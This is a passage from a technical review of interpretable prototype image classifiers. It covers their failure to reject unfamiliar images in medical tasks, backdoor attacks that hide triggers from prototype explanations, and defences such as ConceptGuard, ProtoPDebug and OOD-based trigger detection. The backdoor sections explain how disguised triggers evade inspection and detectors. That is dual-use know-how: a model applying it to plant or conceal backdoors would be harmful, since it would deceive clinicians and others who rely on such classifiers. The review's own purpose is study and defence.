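The first task used ISIC 2019, a collection of close-up photographs of skin lesions, with 25,331 images for training and 8,238 for testing. Baniecki and Biecek reduced its nine classes to two, treating ordinary moles as benign and everything else as malignant. The second task used MURA, a collection of normal and abnormal bone X-rays, with 36,808 images for training and 3,197 for testing.

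They trained PIP-Nets with three backbones (ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-tiny), all pretrained on ImageNet, and repeated each experiment three times, which gave 18 networks before any attack. Average accuracy was 86% to 88% on skin lesions and 81% to 83% on X-rays. The networks had learned their tasks, so a failure of training cannot explain the results on bird images.

The bird photographs came from the same 200-species dataset that Nauta and colleagues used. If Baniecki and Biecek used its 5,794 test photographs, the networks accepted about 3,770 of them on average.

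### How bad 65% is

The 65% acceptance rate is about five times the highest rate in the original paper (12.9%), but below the 95% expected by chance. The class scores apparently carried some information about whether an image was familiar, but far too little to be useful.

The exact distance from chance is uncertain because Baniecki and Biecek write that the result held "even under more favorable thresholds than the proposed 95%". They probably mean stricter cut-offs. If the 65% figure comes from one of those, the FPR95 must be at least 65%.

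The table shows how much this matters. The last column assumes that the scores of familiar and foreign images follow bell curves of equal width, so it is only a rough guide.

| Medical images accepted | Birds accepted by chance | Birds accepted by the network | Approximate AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 65% | 0.81 |
| 90% | 90% | 65% | 0.74 |
| 80% | 80% | 65% | 0.63 |

Under the same assumption, the average of about 6% in the original tests corresponds to an AUROC of 0.99.

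### One paragraph of evidence

Baniecki and Biecek report all of this in one short paragraph. They give no table, and they don't report results for individual backbones or variation between runs, although they do both for their attacks. They don't specify the cut-offs or define what counted as abstaining. They also don't mention the finding in the abstract of the paper published in the journal *Machine Learning*.

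The missing breakdown by backbone could change the conclusion. If the two ResNets accepted 95% of the birds, no better than chance, and ConvNeXt accepted 5%, the average would be 65%. The lesson would then be to avoid ResNets, which would fit the original finding that PIP-Net's prototypes are much more consistent with ConvNeXt. If all three backbones accepted about 65%, the problem would lie in something they share.

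It is also unclear whether the networks had been backdoored. The paragraph comes just after the accuracy and success rates of the attacks, and Baniecki and Biecek refer only to "the models". The attacks involved further training with different loss weights, which could have changed the scores of foreign images. If the networks were backdoored, the figure would be weak evidence of how PIP-Net behaves when trained as its designers intended.

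These gaps are understandable in a side remark, and they don't make the result wrong. The sample of birds was large, and each medical cut-off was based on far more images than the cut-offs in the original tests. MURA has about 1,600 test images per class, compared with 29 for an average bird species, so a few unusual images could not have distorted the cut-offs.

### How the test differed from the original

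Baniecki and Biecek say they could not reproduce the published results, but they did not repeat the original experiment. Their experiment had little in common with it beyond the two backbones and the bird photographs.

| | Original tests | Medical test |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar images | Birds, cars, or cats and dogs | Skin lesions or bone X-rays |
| Number of classes | 200, 196 or 37 | 2 |
| Backbones | ResNet50, ConvNeXt-tiny | Also ResNet-18 |
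| Training without labels | 10 passes | 5 passes |
| Training with labels | 60 passes | 35 passes |
| Foreign images | The other two datasets | Birds |
| Foreign images accepted | 0.9% to 12.9% | About 65% on average |
| Zero-score abstention | Examples, no count | Never |

The original figures could therefore be accurate for birds, cars and pets, but the medical test casts doubt on whether they apply to other uses. That doubt is serious because the method's designers recommend it for high-stakes decisions.

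### Two classes and a default answer

The number of classes is the difference most likely to matter, partly because it changes the scores that training rewards. As calculated earlier, the correct class needs a score of about 42 to reach a 90% share among 200 classes, about 18 among 37, and only 2.8 among two. A network with two classes can reach that score with a single prototype of modest weight, so one accidental match may be enough to give a bird image a score typical of familiar images.

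A network with two classes can also have a default answer. Suppose a skin network has a prototype for plain skin, which appears in every training image and has a weight of 3 for benign. Other prototypes respond to signs of cancer and add up to 9 points for malignant. An ordinary mole scores 3 for benign and 0 for malignant, so benign gets a training share of 91%. A melanoma scores 3 for benign and 9 for malignant, so malignant gets a share of 89%. The network classifies both correctly with very few weights, which the training formula encourages.

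Suppose the blurred, pale background of a bird photograph matches the plain skin prototype. The bird then scores 3 for benign, the same as the mole, so the network doesn't abstain, and no cut-off can reject the bird without also rejecting the mole. A default prototype would be of little use in a network for 200 species, because a score of 3 for one species would give it a share of less than 5%. Training is therefore unlikely to produce such a prototype.

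This mechanism is speculative, and neither group of researchers proposes it, but it would explain why the networks never abstained. Eighteen networks each classifying 5,794 photographs make about 104,000 predictions, so an abstention rate of one in 10,000 would produce about ten abstentions. Finding none suggests a systematic cause, such as a weighted prototype that matches almost any image.

Other medical studies offer some indirect support. In *PIPNet3D*, two radiologists judged that 87% of a PIP-Net's prototypes for Alzheimer's disease were in brain regions that the disease typically affects, but only 54% of its prototypes for healthy brains were. Wienholt and colleagues suggest that ProtoPNet's prototypes may match structures that appear in every chest X-ray, such as the ribs.

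Looking at which class the networks assigned to the birds would be an easy way to test this idea. If they classified nearly all of the birds as benign or normal, a default answer would be the likely cause. An even split between the two classes would suggest many unrelated accidental matches.

### Medical images and a backbone trained on photographs

The other major difference is the type of image. Training on a single kind of image makes feature collapse more likely, which could explain much of the medical PIP-Nets' failure but perhaps not all of it. Ordinary classifiers that Yang and colleagues trained on a single kind of image accepted only 38.9% of images of other kinds, and the PIP-Nets did considerably worse, although the datasets differed.

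Pretraining may have helped the original models more than the medical ones. Nauta and colleagues used backbones pretrained on ImageNet for cars and pets, and on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, for birds. The familiar images in each test therefore resembled the backbone's pretraining images. The backbone needed only modest changes to tell breeds or species apart, and may have kept many of its other features.

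The situation was reversed for the medical networks, since ImageNet contains many birds but is very different from X-rays and images of skin lesions. Pretraining on birds might help the backbone distinguish them from medical images, but it could also make birds harder to reject, because PIP-Net's prototypes are the backbone's own output channels. If a channel once responded to spotted plumage, training could reuse it for spotted moles, and it might still respond strongly to plumage.

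The default settings may have added to the problem. PIP-Net's released code keeps the early layers of the backbone fixed while it first learns the prototypes, and a comment in the code suggests training the whole backbone if the images are very different from ImageNet. Baniecki and Biecek used the default settings. If they left this one unchanged, the model first learned its medical prototypes using early layers trained on everyday photographs.

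One way to test this explanation would be to use a backbone pretrained on medical images, but that might reduce accuracy. In *PIPNet3D*, a ConvNeXt pretrained on medical scans had a balanced accuracy of 69%, compared with 82% for a ResNet-18 pretrained on videos. The two backbones also differed in design, so the gap may have little to do with pretraining.

### Prototype numbers and training length

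A small number of prototypes is a less convincing explanation, because a stray match should be less likely to count towards a class when fewer prototypes carry weight. A backdoored ConvNeXt network for skin lesions used 70 of a possible 768 prototypes, whereas the original cat and dog model used 172. In the earlier illustration with ten random matches, the chance that all ten miss the weighted prototypes would be 38% for the skin model, compared with 8% for the cat and dog model. Based on the count alone, the skin model should therefore abstain more often, and only unusually broad prototypes could reverse this.

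Training length is also a weak explanation. The medical networks made fewer passes through their training images than the original bird model, but they had many more images and made more updates in both stages. In the second stage, with batches of 64, the bird model made about 5,600 updates, the skin networks about 13,900 and the X-ray networks about 20,100.

However, stopping after 35 passes could have left the class weights unsettled. PIP-Net's released code gradually lowers their learning rate and resets it every ten passes. A 60-pass run ends at the bottom of a cycle, when the weights barely change, but a 35-pass run ends halfway through one, at about half the maximum rate. If Baniecki and Biecek kept this schedule, training for five more passes would show whether stopping mid-cycle made a difference.

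### Differences in how abstention was counted

The finding that the networks never abstained could be partly an artefact of the evaluation. Softmax gives every prototype a match above zero, however small, at every patch, so presence scores are never exactly zero, and neither is the score of any class with at least one nonzero weight. PIP-Net's class scores can reach zero only because it ignores presence scores below 0.1. If the evaluation left out this step and looked for scores of exactly zero, it would find no abstention on any image.

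Baniecki and Biecek's formal description of PIP-Net does not include this step, but they may still have applied it, since they used the released code. Even then, the result would depend on whether they also counted near-zero scores as abstention, and the original paper gives no cutoff for such scores. Leaving out the step would be much less likely to explain the 65%, because it would affect the scores of medical images and birds alike.

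The optional bias term mentioned earlier could also have prevented zero scores, and the PIP-Net documentation suggests it for tasks like these two medical ones. But Baniecki and Biecek describe a last layer with weights only, so they probably didn't use a bias term.

A quarter of the images in the skin test set show lesions of an "unknown" class, which Baniecki and Biecek counted as malignant to simulate the need for human oversight. If they set the cut-offs on test images, as PIP-Net's released code does, they treated these unfamiliar lesions as familiar. A modest number of poorly matched lesions could then have lowered the cut-offs, so that more bird images were accepted. This cannot be the main explanation, because the X-ray test set has no such group and the acceptance rate was about 65% there too.

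The unknown lesions also provide a small test of abstention on near OOD images. The ConvNeXt networks classified 87.6% of the skin test set correctly. Even if all the errors, 12.4% of the set, were on unknown lesions, the networks must have classified at least half of the unknown lesions as malignant. Unless a tie at zero counted as malignant, they gave those lesions a positive score instead of abstaining. Classifying an unfamiliar lesion as malignant may be a safe mistake, since a doctor would then look at it, but the network's output would not show the doctor that the lesion was unfamiliar.

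### Other medical studies of prototype networks

Earlier research on medical PIP-Nets focused on questions other than abstention. *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net* (2023) evaluated the network's accuracy and interpretability for detecting fractures and diagnosing skin cancer. Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues found that its decisions were in line with medical classification standards, even though it had learned only from labels for whole images. This is good evidence that the prototypes can be medically meaningful, but a network that uses sensible features on skin lesions can still find matches for them in an image of a bird.

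*PIPNet3D* lists abstention on OOD data among the properties that make PIP-Net attractive for medicine. Its experiments, on 307 scans of healthy people and 243 of people with Alzheimer's disease, measured accuracy and prototype quality. It leaves OOD tests to future work and proposes using patients of different ages or with intermediate levels of dementia. These would be much harder cases than birds. A scan showing early dementia may also be ambiguous rather than unfamiliar, so the network should find evidence for both classes instead of none.

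Independent researchers have had trouble getting prototype networks to work at all on some medical images. Wienholt and colleagues trained ProtoPNet to detect 14 findings in chest X-rays. It had an average AUROC of 0.502, so it separated patients with a finding from those without it almost exactly as well as chance (0.5). For 13 of the 14 findings, the best cut-off they found labelled every patient as positive. An ordinary classifier averaged 0.908, so the images contained the information needed to detect the findings.

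They attribute the failure mainly to ProtoPNet's assumption that each image belongs to one class. Training pushes the patches of an image away from the prototypes of other classes, which makes no sense if a patient has both an enlarged heart and fluid in the lungs. Baniecki and Biecek's networks don't have this problem, because each of their images had a single label. But the X-ray study shows that a design that works well on birds and cars can fail on medical images for reasons its developers had no chance to discover.

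Loose matching occurs on ordinary photographs too. *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022), which predates PIP-Net, examined several earlier prototype methods. One prototype showed the skis of a snowmobile, but in test images it matched wheels, tracks and whole vehicles. It is not surprising that a prototype that matches this loosely within its own class can also match a foreign image.

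### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The first step would be to run the original evaluation on the medical networks before any attack and report each backbone separately. This would require no new training if the networks still exist. Counting the medical images that receive zero scores would also help, because a network that abstains on neither birds nor its hardest medical images may be unable to abstain at all.

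The medical test changed both the number of classes and the type of image, so the next step would be to vary them separately. The datasets make this easy because the cat and dog photographs can be divided into 37 breeds or just cats and dogs, and the skin images have eight types of lesion for training as well as the two broad classes. The table shows the share of birds accepted in the two existing tests and lists the two tests that would complete the comparison.

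| | Two classes | More classes |
|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | To be tested | 12.9% (37 breeds) |
| Skin lesions | About 65% | To be tested (8 lesion types) |

If a network that only distinguishes cats from dogs also accepted about 65% of birds, the number of classes would be the main cause. If it still accepted about 13%, and the network for eight types of lesion accepted about 65%, the cause would be the type of image or the pretraining. A mixed result is quite possible, since more than one cause could contribute. All four networks should have the same backbone and training schedule.

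Like the original tests, the medical test needs an ordinary classifier with the same backbone for comparison. If that classifier, with a cut-off on its highest softmax probability, also accepted 65% of the birds, the problem would be in the features. If it accepted only 20%, the prototypes or the way PIP-Net adds them up would be making rejection worse.

Bird photographs are a useful minimum test, but clinics are more likely to upload a scan of the wrong body part or a sample prepared in a different laboratory. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of benchmarks for OOD detection in medical imaging, includes scripts that turn existing medical datasets into familiar and foreign sets. One of its benchmarks draws on 503 microscope slides of stained tissue, divided into ten domains. Developers could train a PIP-Net on slides from one domain and count how often it abstains on slides from the other nine.

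## Backdoored and manipulated prototype networks

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone trains into a model. The model works normally until an input contains a particular mark, called the trigger, and then it gives a wrong answer. For example, a clinic could download a skin cancer classifier that does well on every test image but calls a melanoma benign whenever a small coloured patch appears in the corner. The attack success rate is the share of images with the trigger whose prediction changes.

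Abstention may not protect against the backdoor, even though ordinary skin images don't contain the coloured patch, because a network can respond to a trigger without flagging the whole image as unfamiliar. Baniecki and Biecek's experiments show that the network's explanations may not expose the backdoor either.

### Why a trigger need not cause abstention

PIP-Net abstains only when no class scores any points, and a small trigger leaves most of the image unchanged. In the earlier example with three bird classes, a sparrow scored 15.4 for its head and wing. Suppose someone puts a sticker on the plain background in the corner of that photograph. The sticker cannot take points away because no weight is negative, so the sparrow still scores 15.4. The network does not abstain, and its answer is still right.

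Suppose the network has a backdoor that makes the sticker match the woodpecker's red crown perfectly and also weakens the match with the sparrow's head from 0.9 to 0.2. The woodpecker scores 12 and the sparrow 8.4, so the network wrongly predicts a woodpecker, with a score far from zero. A cut-off doesn't help, because 12 is the highest score any woodpecker can get in this small network. A cut-off that rejected the sticker image would also reject every real woodpecker.

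Requiring every patch to match some prototype may even help the attacker. Baniecki and Biecek suggest that a backdoor could work because the trigger has no prototype of its own, so the network matches it to a different prototype.

A backdoored network's training data also included images with the trigger. Such images are therefore in-distribution for the network, even though they are out-of-distribution relative to the clinic's own images. Because the network was trained to give them a confident wrong answer, their scores should look much like those of familiar images.

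*Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (2024) points out a further difficulty for OOD detectors in general. Researchers usually test them on images that show different things from the training images, but a trigger changes some pixels without changing the meaning of the image, as when someone adds a coloured patch to the corner of a melanoma image.

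### Two hidden backdoors in PIP-Net

Baniecki and Biecek tested whether someone with full access to a PIP-Net and its training data could add a backdoor without it showing in the explanations. They used the skin lesion and bone X-ray tasks described earlier, with small marks in the corners of the images as triggers.

The backdoor attack has two versions. In the first, called disguising, the explanation is meant to stay the same while the prediction flips. In the second, called a red herring, the explanation is meant to change to support the new prediction, which draws attention away from the trigger. The table shows the attack success rates and how many percentage points of accuracy the networks lost on ordinary images.

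| Images | Backbone | Disguising: success | Disguising: accuracy lost | Red herring: success | Red herring: accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | ResNet-18 | 87.8% | 2.0 | 89.1% | 0.5 |
| Skin lesions | ResNet-50 | 81.6% | 4.8 | 90.5% | 1.2 |
| Skin lesions | ConvNeXt-tiny | 91.0% | 0.1 | 97.3% | 0.0 |
| Bone X-rays | ResNet-18 | 77.1% | 4.5 | 77.9% | 6.4 |
| Bone X-rays | ResNet-50 | 74.6% | 5.3 | 84.5% | 2.7 |
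| Bone X-rays | ConvNeXt-tiny | 83.6% | 2.4 | 95.8% | 0.4 |

According to the paper's text, the backdoor lowers accuracy by up to 5 percentage points, but the results include a drop of 6.4 points, from 81.2% to 74.8%. That drop is an average over three runs and is uncertain, because accuracy varied widely between them (a standard deviation of 7.4 points). A drop that large might make a buyer suspicious. But the ConvNeXt networks for skin lesions lost almost no accuracy, so testing them on ordinary images would not reveal the backdoor.

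ConvNeXt was the easiest backbone to attack on both tasks. It was also the most accurate, and it had the most consistent prototypes in the original PIP-Net tests. So choosing ConvNeXt for the quality of its explanations doesn't make a network safer against this kind of attack.

The matches shown in an explanation add up to the class scores, so the explanation must change when the prediction flips. With two classes, though, the change can be small. In the earlier example, an ordinary mole scored 3 for benign and 0 for malignant. If one prototype has a weight of 9 for malignant, a presence score of 0.4 adds 3.6 points and flips the prediction. Baniecki and Biecek show an example in which a single plausible prototype flipped the prediction. A doctor would see nearly the same explanation as before, plus one reasonable-looking match.

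They also measured how much the matches in each image differed from those of the original network. Adding the trigger multiplied this difference by an average of only 1.3 in the disguising version and 26 in the red herring version. The red herring average was high mostly because of ConvNeXt, for which the ratios were about 39 and 88. For the ResNets they were between 4 and 11.

The disguise sometimes failed. In some images the prediction did not change, and in others the explanation highlighted the trigger. These failures mostly involved one particular corner or one particular mark, so someone who checked many explanations of images with triggers might notice a pattern, but they would first need to have such images.

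The paper gives no separate abstention rate for images with triggers. Since its networks accepted most bird photographs as familiar, they would be unlikely to reject a skin image with a small mark in one corner. An easy check would be to apply the cut-offs for clean images to the same test images with triggers added. If about 95% of these passed, as with clean images, threshold rejection would offer no protection.

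### Why inspecting every prototype does not reveal the backdoor

A careful buyer might look through all the prototypes before using a network. This is feasible with PIP-Net, since one of the backdoored skin networks used only 70. For each prototype, the buyer would see the ten image patches that match it best.

Those patches come from ordinary images without the trigger, so if a prototype responds to both irregular moles and the trigger, all ten of its patches will show irregular moles. A reader can't tell from them what else would activate the prototype.

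Unfamiliar images raise the same difficulty. A prototype's best matches among bird photographs may all be red crowns, but a user can't tell from them whether a tail light would match it too. By inspecting prototypes, a user can discover that a network relies on something undesirable in familiar images, but learns little about how the network will respond to other kinds of images.

### A bird classifier with car prototypes

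Baniecki and Biecek also manipulated ProtoViT, a 2024 prototype network built on a vision transformer, in which every image patch can influence the features of every other patch. Each prototype has up to four parts, and the network adds up their cosine similarities to the image, so a perfect match scores 4. The manipulation exploits ProtoViT's projection step, which ProtoPNet also has.

To find out whether a bird classifier needs prototypes that show birds, Baniecki and Biecek replaced the prototypes with patches from photographs of cars, or of 13 kinds of bird outside the 200 training species. The table shows the accuracy of the resulting networks on birds.

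| Backbone | Original prototypes | Prototypes from other birds | Prototypes from cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |

The best network lost only 1.5 points of accuracy with car prototypes, and it did just as well with them as with prototypes of other birds. Its 85.7% accuracy is almost identical to the 85.8% that ProtoViT's developers published for the same backbone. Good accuracy is therefore not evidence that the prototypes mean what they appear to mean.

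One plausible explanation is that the prototypes act as landmarks. A person can find their position on a map from their distances to enough landmarks, whatever the landmarks are. Similarly, the last layer can identify a bird from its similarities to 2,000 fixed points in the latent space, even if those points came from cars. The smallest backbone lost the most accuracy, so this doesn't work equally well in every latent space.

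Some of the matches were strong. When the network correctly identified one least auklet, a small seabird, the most important feature was a match between the bird's eye and a car headlight, which scored 3.23 out of 4. In other cases it matched black wings with black car doors, or a black head with a dark car window.

These matches undermine the principle of "no match, no answer". Cosine similarity is symmetric, so if a bird's eye matches a headlight prototype, a headlight would match a prototype with the features of that eye equally well. If a bird classifier were shown a car, the headlight could then count as strong evidence for a bird, even though people see no resemblance.

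The experiment doesn't show how often this would happen. Baniecki and Biecek searched more than 8,000 car photographs for the patches closest to the existing prototypes, so a typical car might contain no patch that close. They also didn't test whether ProtoViT could distinguish cars from birds. Like ProtoPNet, it assigns every input to a class, so it would need a threshold to reject an input.

Baniecki and Biecek acknowledge that PIP-Net is safe from this manipulation because it has no projection step. But the pictures that represent its prototypes still depend on which images someone chooses to display. If a developer searched car photographs for the patches with the highest presence scores, a PIP-Net trained on birds would also appear to have car prototypes, without any change to the network.

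### When similar features look different to people

In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann and colleagues had already questioned whether closeness in the latent space means visual similarity. They trained ProtoPNets with three backbones on the 200 bird species. They then added imperceptible noise to photographs that the networks classified correctly.

With the noise added, a prototype of a bird's head matched the stomach of the bird in the photograph, in one example more strongly than it had matched the head before. The similarity scores were often above 4, which is very high for these networks. Every photograph was still classified correctly, so the absurd explanations could not be detected from the accuracy.

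The JPEG experiment mentioned earlier came close to creating a backdoor by accident. Hoffmann and colleagues applied strong JPEG compression to the training images of 100 of the 200 species, and the networks learned to use the compression artefacts as evidence for those species. Accuracy and similarity scores both dropped when the networks were tested on uncompressed images of the same birds. The explanations highlighted parts of the bird and did not show that the artefacts mattered.

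This could easily happen in medicine, where images of one disease may come mostly from one hospital's equipment. The artefacts would then work like an unintended trigger. Hoffmann and colleagues found that data augmentation and adversarial training, which includes deliberately disturbed images, made ProtoPNet more robust but less accurate.

*Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) compared several designs under low-level changes to images and found that PIP-Net's prototypes were the most robust, both in where they matched and in how strongly. PIP-Net may therefore be more stable under ordinary variation between cameras or scanners, but this is weaker evidence that it resists deliberate attacks, because an attacker can search for a change that works. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) trained a newer prototype network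 on images of ballots and found it as vulnerable to attack as ordinary networks, judged by accuracy alone.

### Whether people notice wrong predictions

Prototype explanations could still be a safeguard if people noticed when the matches made no sense. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested this in *HIVE* with explanations from four methods, including two prototype networks, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. ProtoTree checks prototypes one after another along the branches of a decision tree. Each study had 50 online participants, most of whom were not experts in machine learning.

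In one task, participants saw a bird photograph and the explanation for one prediction, then judged whether the prediction was correct. The researchers left out species names so participants had to rely on the explanation. Participants accepted 73.2% of correct predictions and 53.6% of wrong ones with ProtoPNet, compared with 66.0% and 62.8% with ProtoTree.

ProtoPNet's explanations therefore carried some information, but participants caught fewer than half of its errors. None of the errors in this study were caused by a backdoor. The explanation for a backdoored prediction can look as convincing as one for a correct prediction, and people might then accept the backdoored prediction about as often as they accepted correct ones.

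In a harder task, participants saw explanations for four possible species and had to pick the correct one. Comparing explanations side by side makes it harder for people to simply agree with the network. On images that the network had classified correctly, participants succeeded 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree, compared with 25% for guessing. GradCAM, which adds heatmaps to an ordinary classifier, did better, at 71.2%.

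Kim and colleagues also asked participants to rate how similar the matched patches looked. For ProtoTree, the correlation between the participants' ratings and the network's scores was only 0.06. For ProtoPNet, the study found no significant relationship. These results, from ordinary images without added noise, support Hoffmann and colleagues' concern.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE for asking people to rate vague qualities on a fine scale, which it says they do unreliably, and for hiding the similarity values that the networks use. Kim and colleagues simplified the explanations because the full versions overwhelmed people in pilot tests. They acknowledge that their set-up was far from real use and that an ideal study would involve experts. A dermatologist might notice a strange match on a skin image that an online participant would miss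 on a bird, but these results are not evidence of that.

### Concept bottleneck models as an alternative

Baniecki and Biecek recommend considering concept bottleneck models for secure applications. Such a model predicts named concepts, such as "olive eyes", and then predicts the class from them. People supply the concept labels for training, so nobody has to guess a concept's meaning from image patches. A user can compare the predicted concepts with the image and notice, for example, that the model predicted olive eyes for a bird with black eyes.

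In *Guarding the Gate*, Lai, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested a defence against two backdoor attacks from their own earlier work, so Baniecki and Biecek's statement that no work exists on backdoors in these models was already out of date. The trigger in both attacks is a pattern of concept values rather than a mark on the image. On the bird dataset, the weaker attack succeeded 44.7% of the time and the stronger one 89.7%, while accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by only about three points.

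Their defence, ConceptGuard, sorts the concepts into groups, trains a separate classifier on each group and takes a majority vote. A trigger then has to corrupt several classifiers to change the result. On birds, the attack success rates fell to 11.6% and 17.2%.

ConceptGuard also comes with a guarantee, but it doesn't cover these attacks. The prediction cannot change if the number of concepts in the trigger is at most

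(votes for the winning class − votes for the runner-up) / 2

With the four groups used for birds, the best possible vote is four to none, so the guarantee covers at most two concepts. The triggers in the bird experiment used 20 concepts. The defence did measurably improve results, but a different attack might do better against it.

The improvement also depended on the number of groups. On a dataset of 50 kinds of animal, the stronger attack succeeded 63.8% of the time without the defence, 67.5% with five groups and 9.2% with six. A developer who didn't know the trigger could not tell in advance which number was safe.

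### Correcting prototypes and repairing networks

People can object to particular prototypes in a prototype network, which gives these networks a practical advantage over ordinary classifiers. *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2022) presents ProtoPDebug, a method that uses these objections to correct the network. A person looks at the training images that best match each prototype and marks any prototype that responds to something irrelevant. Further training penalises the network for using anything similar, and the process repeats until the person finds no more problems.

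One test of ProtoPDebug resembles a visible backdoor. The training images for three of five bird species had a coloured square added, with a different colour for each species. ProtoPNet learned the squares as prototypes and did badly on test images without them. After a person marked one example of each square, ProtoPDebug performed as well as a network trained without the squares.

They also applied the method to chest X-rays, where earlier research had found that networks recognised COVID-19 partly from annotations and other traces of how the images were made. Over several rounds of correction, the F1 score, which combines the share of cases found with the share of positive predictions that are correct, rose from 0.26 to 0.54, a large improvement but still weak for a diagnostic test. On natural bird photographs, correcting one problem sometimes exposed another. For example, when the network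 could no longer use tree branches to recognise one species, it began to use a chain.

Baniecki and Biecek suggest ProtoPDebug as a possible defence against manipulation. It relies on the irrelevant feature appearing as a prototype, as the coloured squares did. A disguised backdoor is designed not to appear as a prototype, so the person reviewing the prototypes would have nothing to mark. Bontempelli and colleagues tested ProtoPDebug on accidental shortcuts, not deliberate backdoors, and warn that a malicious annotator could use the feedback to corrupt the model.

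*Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense* (A, Samavedam and colleagues, 2025) repairs the network without first finding the trigger. It uses "prototype" differently, to mean the average internal features of a class. A backdoor moves images with the trigger towards the class the attacker chose. The defence trains the network a little more on clean images, about 5% of the original training set, and penalises movement in that direction.

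On CIFAR-10, the defence cut the success rate of a simple patch trigger from 88.9% to 0.8%, while accuracy fell from 92.3% to 90.7%. Further training on the clean images alone reduced this trigger's success rate to 8.4%, but left that of a more sophisticated trigger at 99.9%. In face recognition, the defence reduced the success rate of a tattoo trigger from 72.1% to 2.4%. Results were worse on TinyImageNet, where the patch trigger still worked 18.4% of the time and accuracy fell from 57.1% to 48.5%. Across all tests, the average loss was about 7% of the original accuracy.

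The tests of this defence used ordinary classifiers. Baniecki and Biecek's backdoors also have no single target class, since they swap benign and malignant predictions. The closest comparison is a variant of the defence that needs no target class, which did well against backdoors that shift every class to the next one. For the bone X-ray task, using 5% of the training set would require about 1,840 images that the clinic knows to be clean. After the repair, someone would have to inspect the prototypes again, because further training could change what they respond to.

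### Using OOD detectors to find triggers

Some OOD detectors can find triggers if they use more than the class scores. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Overlap Index* (2024) treats images with triggers as OOD and assumes the user has ten clean images per class. For most triggers, its detector caught over 96% of the triggered images at a cut-off that accepted 95% of the clean ones (an FPR95 below 4%). Other OOD detectors did poorly on the more advanced triggers.

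*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) reports similar success with CLIP, a model that learns from pairs of images and captions. Poisoned training examples stood out from their neighbours in the latent space, and detectors that compare each example with its nearest neighbours separated them from clean ones with AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.99.

But this works only if the backdoor affects the features that the detector examines. *DetectViT* (2026) tested two feature-based detectors on an attack that changes only the final classification layer. The features of triggered images then look just like those of clean ones, and the detectors caught 50.2% and 5.0% of the triggered images. The paper's own detector looks for differences between the attention heads in a vision transformer, so it could not be applied unchanged to PIP-Net's convolutional backbones.

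These results suggest that a feature-based detector would find PIP-Net's red herring backdoor more easily than the disguised one. The red herring changed the prototype matches greatly, while the disguised backdoor kept them close to the original network's. Both could still pass a cut-off on the class scores, because an input passes if its score is high for any class.

An attacker can also target the detector itself. Taghavi and Mirzaei (2024), in *Backdooring Outlier Detection Methods*, report an attack on a face dataset that left the AUROC at 0.979 for ordinary images but reduced it to 0.027 for images with triggers. With triggers, the detector almost always ranked familiar and foreign images in the wrong order.

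## Prototype-based detectors that make no claim to interpretability

PIP-Net uses the same scores to classify an image, explain the classification and judge whether the image is familiar. Some OOD detectors use prototypes only to judge familiarity. Their prototypes are reference points in the latent space that people are not meant to inspect. These detectors reject many far OOD images, which suggests that the failures of interpretable networks on unfamiliar images come from how those networks use prototypes rather than from prototypes themselves. The detectors still have difficulty with new classes that resemble the familiar ones.

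### CIDER and the space between classes

*How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Ming, Sun and colleagues, 2022) introduced CIDER, which has one prototype per class. The network turns a whole image into a vector of 128 numbers and scales it to length 1, so every image becomes a point on a hypersphere (a sphere with many dimensions). Each class's prototype is a running average of its training images' points.

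Training combines two losses. The compactness loss raises the share of the correct class c in

share of class c = exp(z·μ_c / τ) / sum of exp(z·μ_j / τ) over all classes

Here z is the image's point, μ_c is the prototype of class c, z·μ_c is the cosine of the angle between them, and τ is the temperature, a constant set to 0.1. The dispersion loss pushes the prototypes of different classes apart.

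Ming and colleagues argue that images from unfamiliar classes tend to land between the familiar ones, as a fox might between cats and dogs. Spacing the familiar classes further apart should make such images easier to detect. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training left the prototypes 67.2° apart on average, with images 24.5° from their own prototype. An image halfway between two prototypes would be 33.6° from each, only 9.1° further than a typical familiar image is from its own. With CIDER, the prototypes were 87.5° apart and images 21.4° from their own, which increases that difference to 22.4°.

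CIDER scores a new image by its cosine similarity to its k-th most similar training image, without using the prototypes. For CIFAR-100, k is set to 300. That dataset has 500 training images per class, so a familiar image can have 300 close neighbours from its own class, while an unfamiliar image usually lacks that many close neighbours.

Adding the dispersion loss to the compactness loss raised the average AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 0.857 to 0.877, but the effect varied with the kind of unfamiliar image. The AUROC rose from 0.858 to 0.963 on one set of scene photographs (LSUN) and fell from 0.796 to 0.734 on another (Places365).

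### PALM and several prototypes per class

A single prototype may represent a varied class badly, so Lu, Gong and colleagues (2024) used six per class in *Learning with Mixture of Prototypes for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Their method, PALM, links each training image to the five closest prototypes of its class, weights each link, and spreads the images across the prototypes so they don't all cluster around one.

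The first loss works like CIDER's compactness loss, except that each class's term is a weighted sum over its prototypes. The second pulls prototypes of the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart.

PALM's score is the Mahalanobis distance from the image's backbone features to the nearest class. In its common form, the distance to class c is

(h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

where h is the image's features, μ_c is now the average features of class c, and Σ describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. A deviation counts for more in a direction in which familiar images hardly vary. The six prototypes play no part in the score, so PALM, like CIDER, uses prototypes only to arrange the latent space.

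Comparing the two papers can separate the effect of training from that of the score. The table shows FPR95s on far OOD images for networks that all have a ResNet-34 backbone and CIFAR-100 as the familiar images.

| Training | Nearest-neighbour score | Mahalanobis score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard contrastive loss | 60.2% | 67.2% |
| CIDER | 46.9% | 44.4% |
| PALM | 30.2% | 28.0% |
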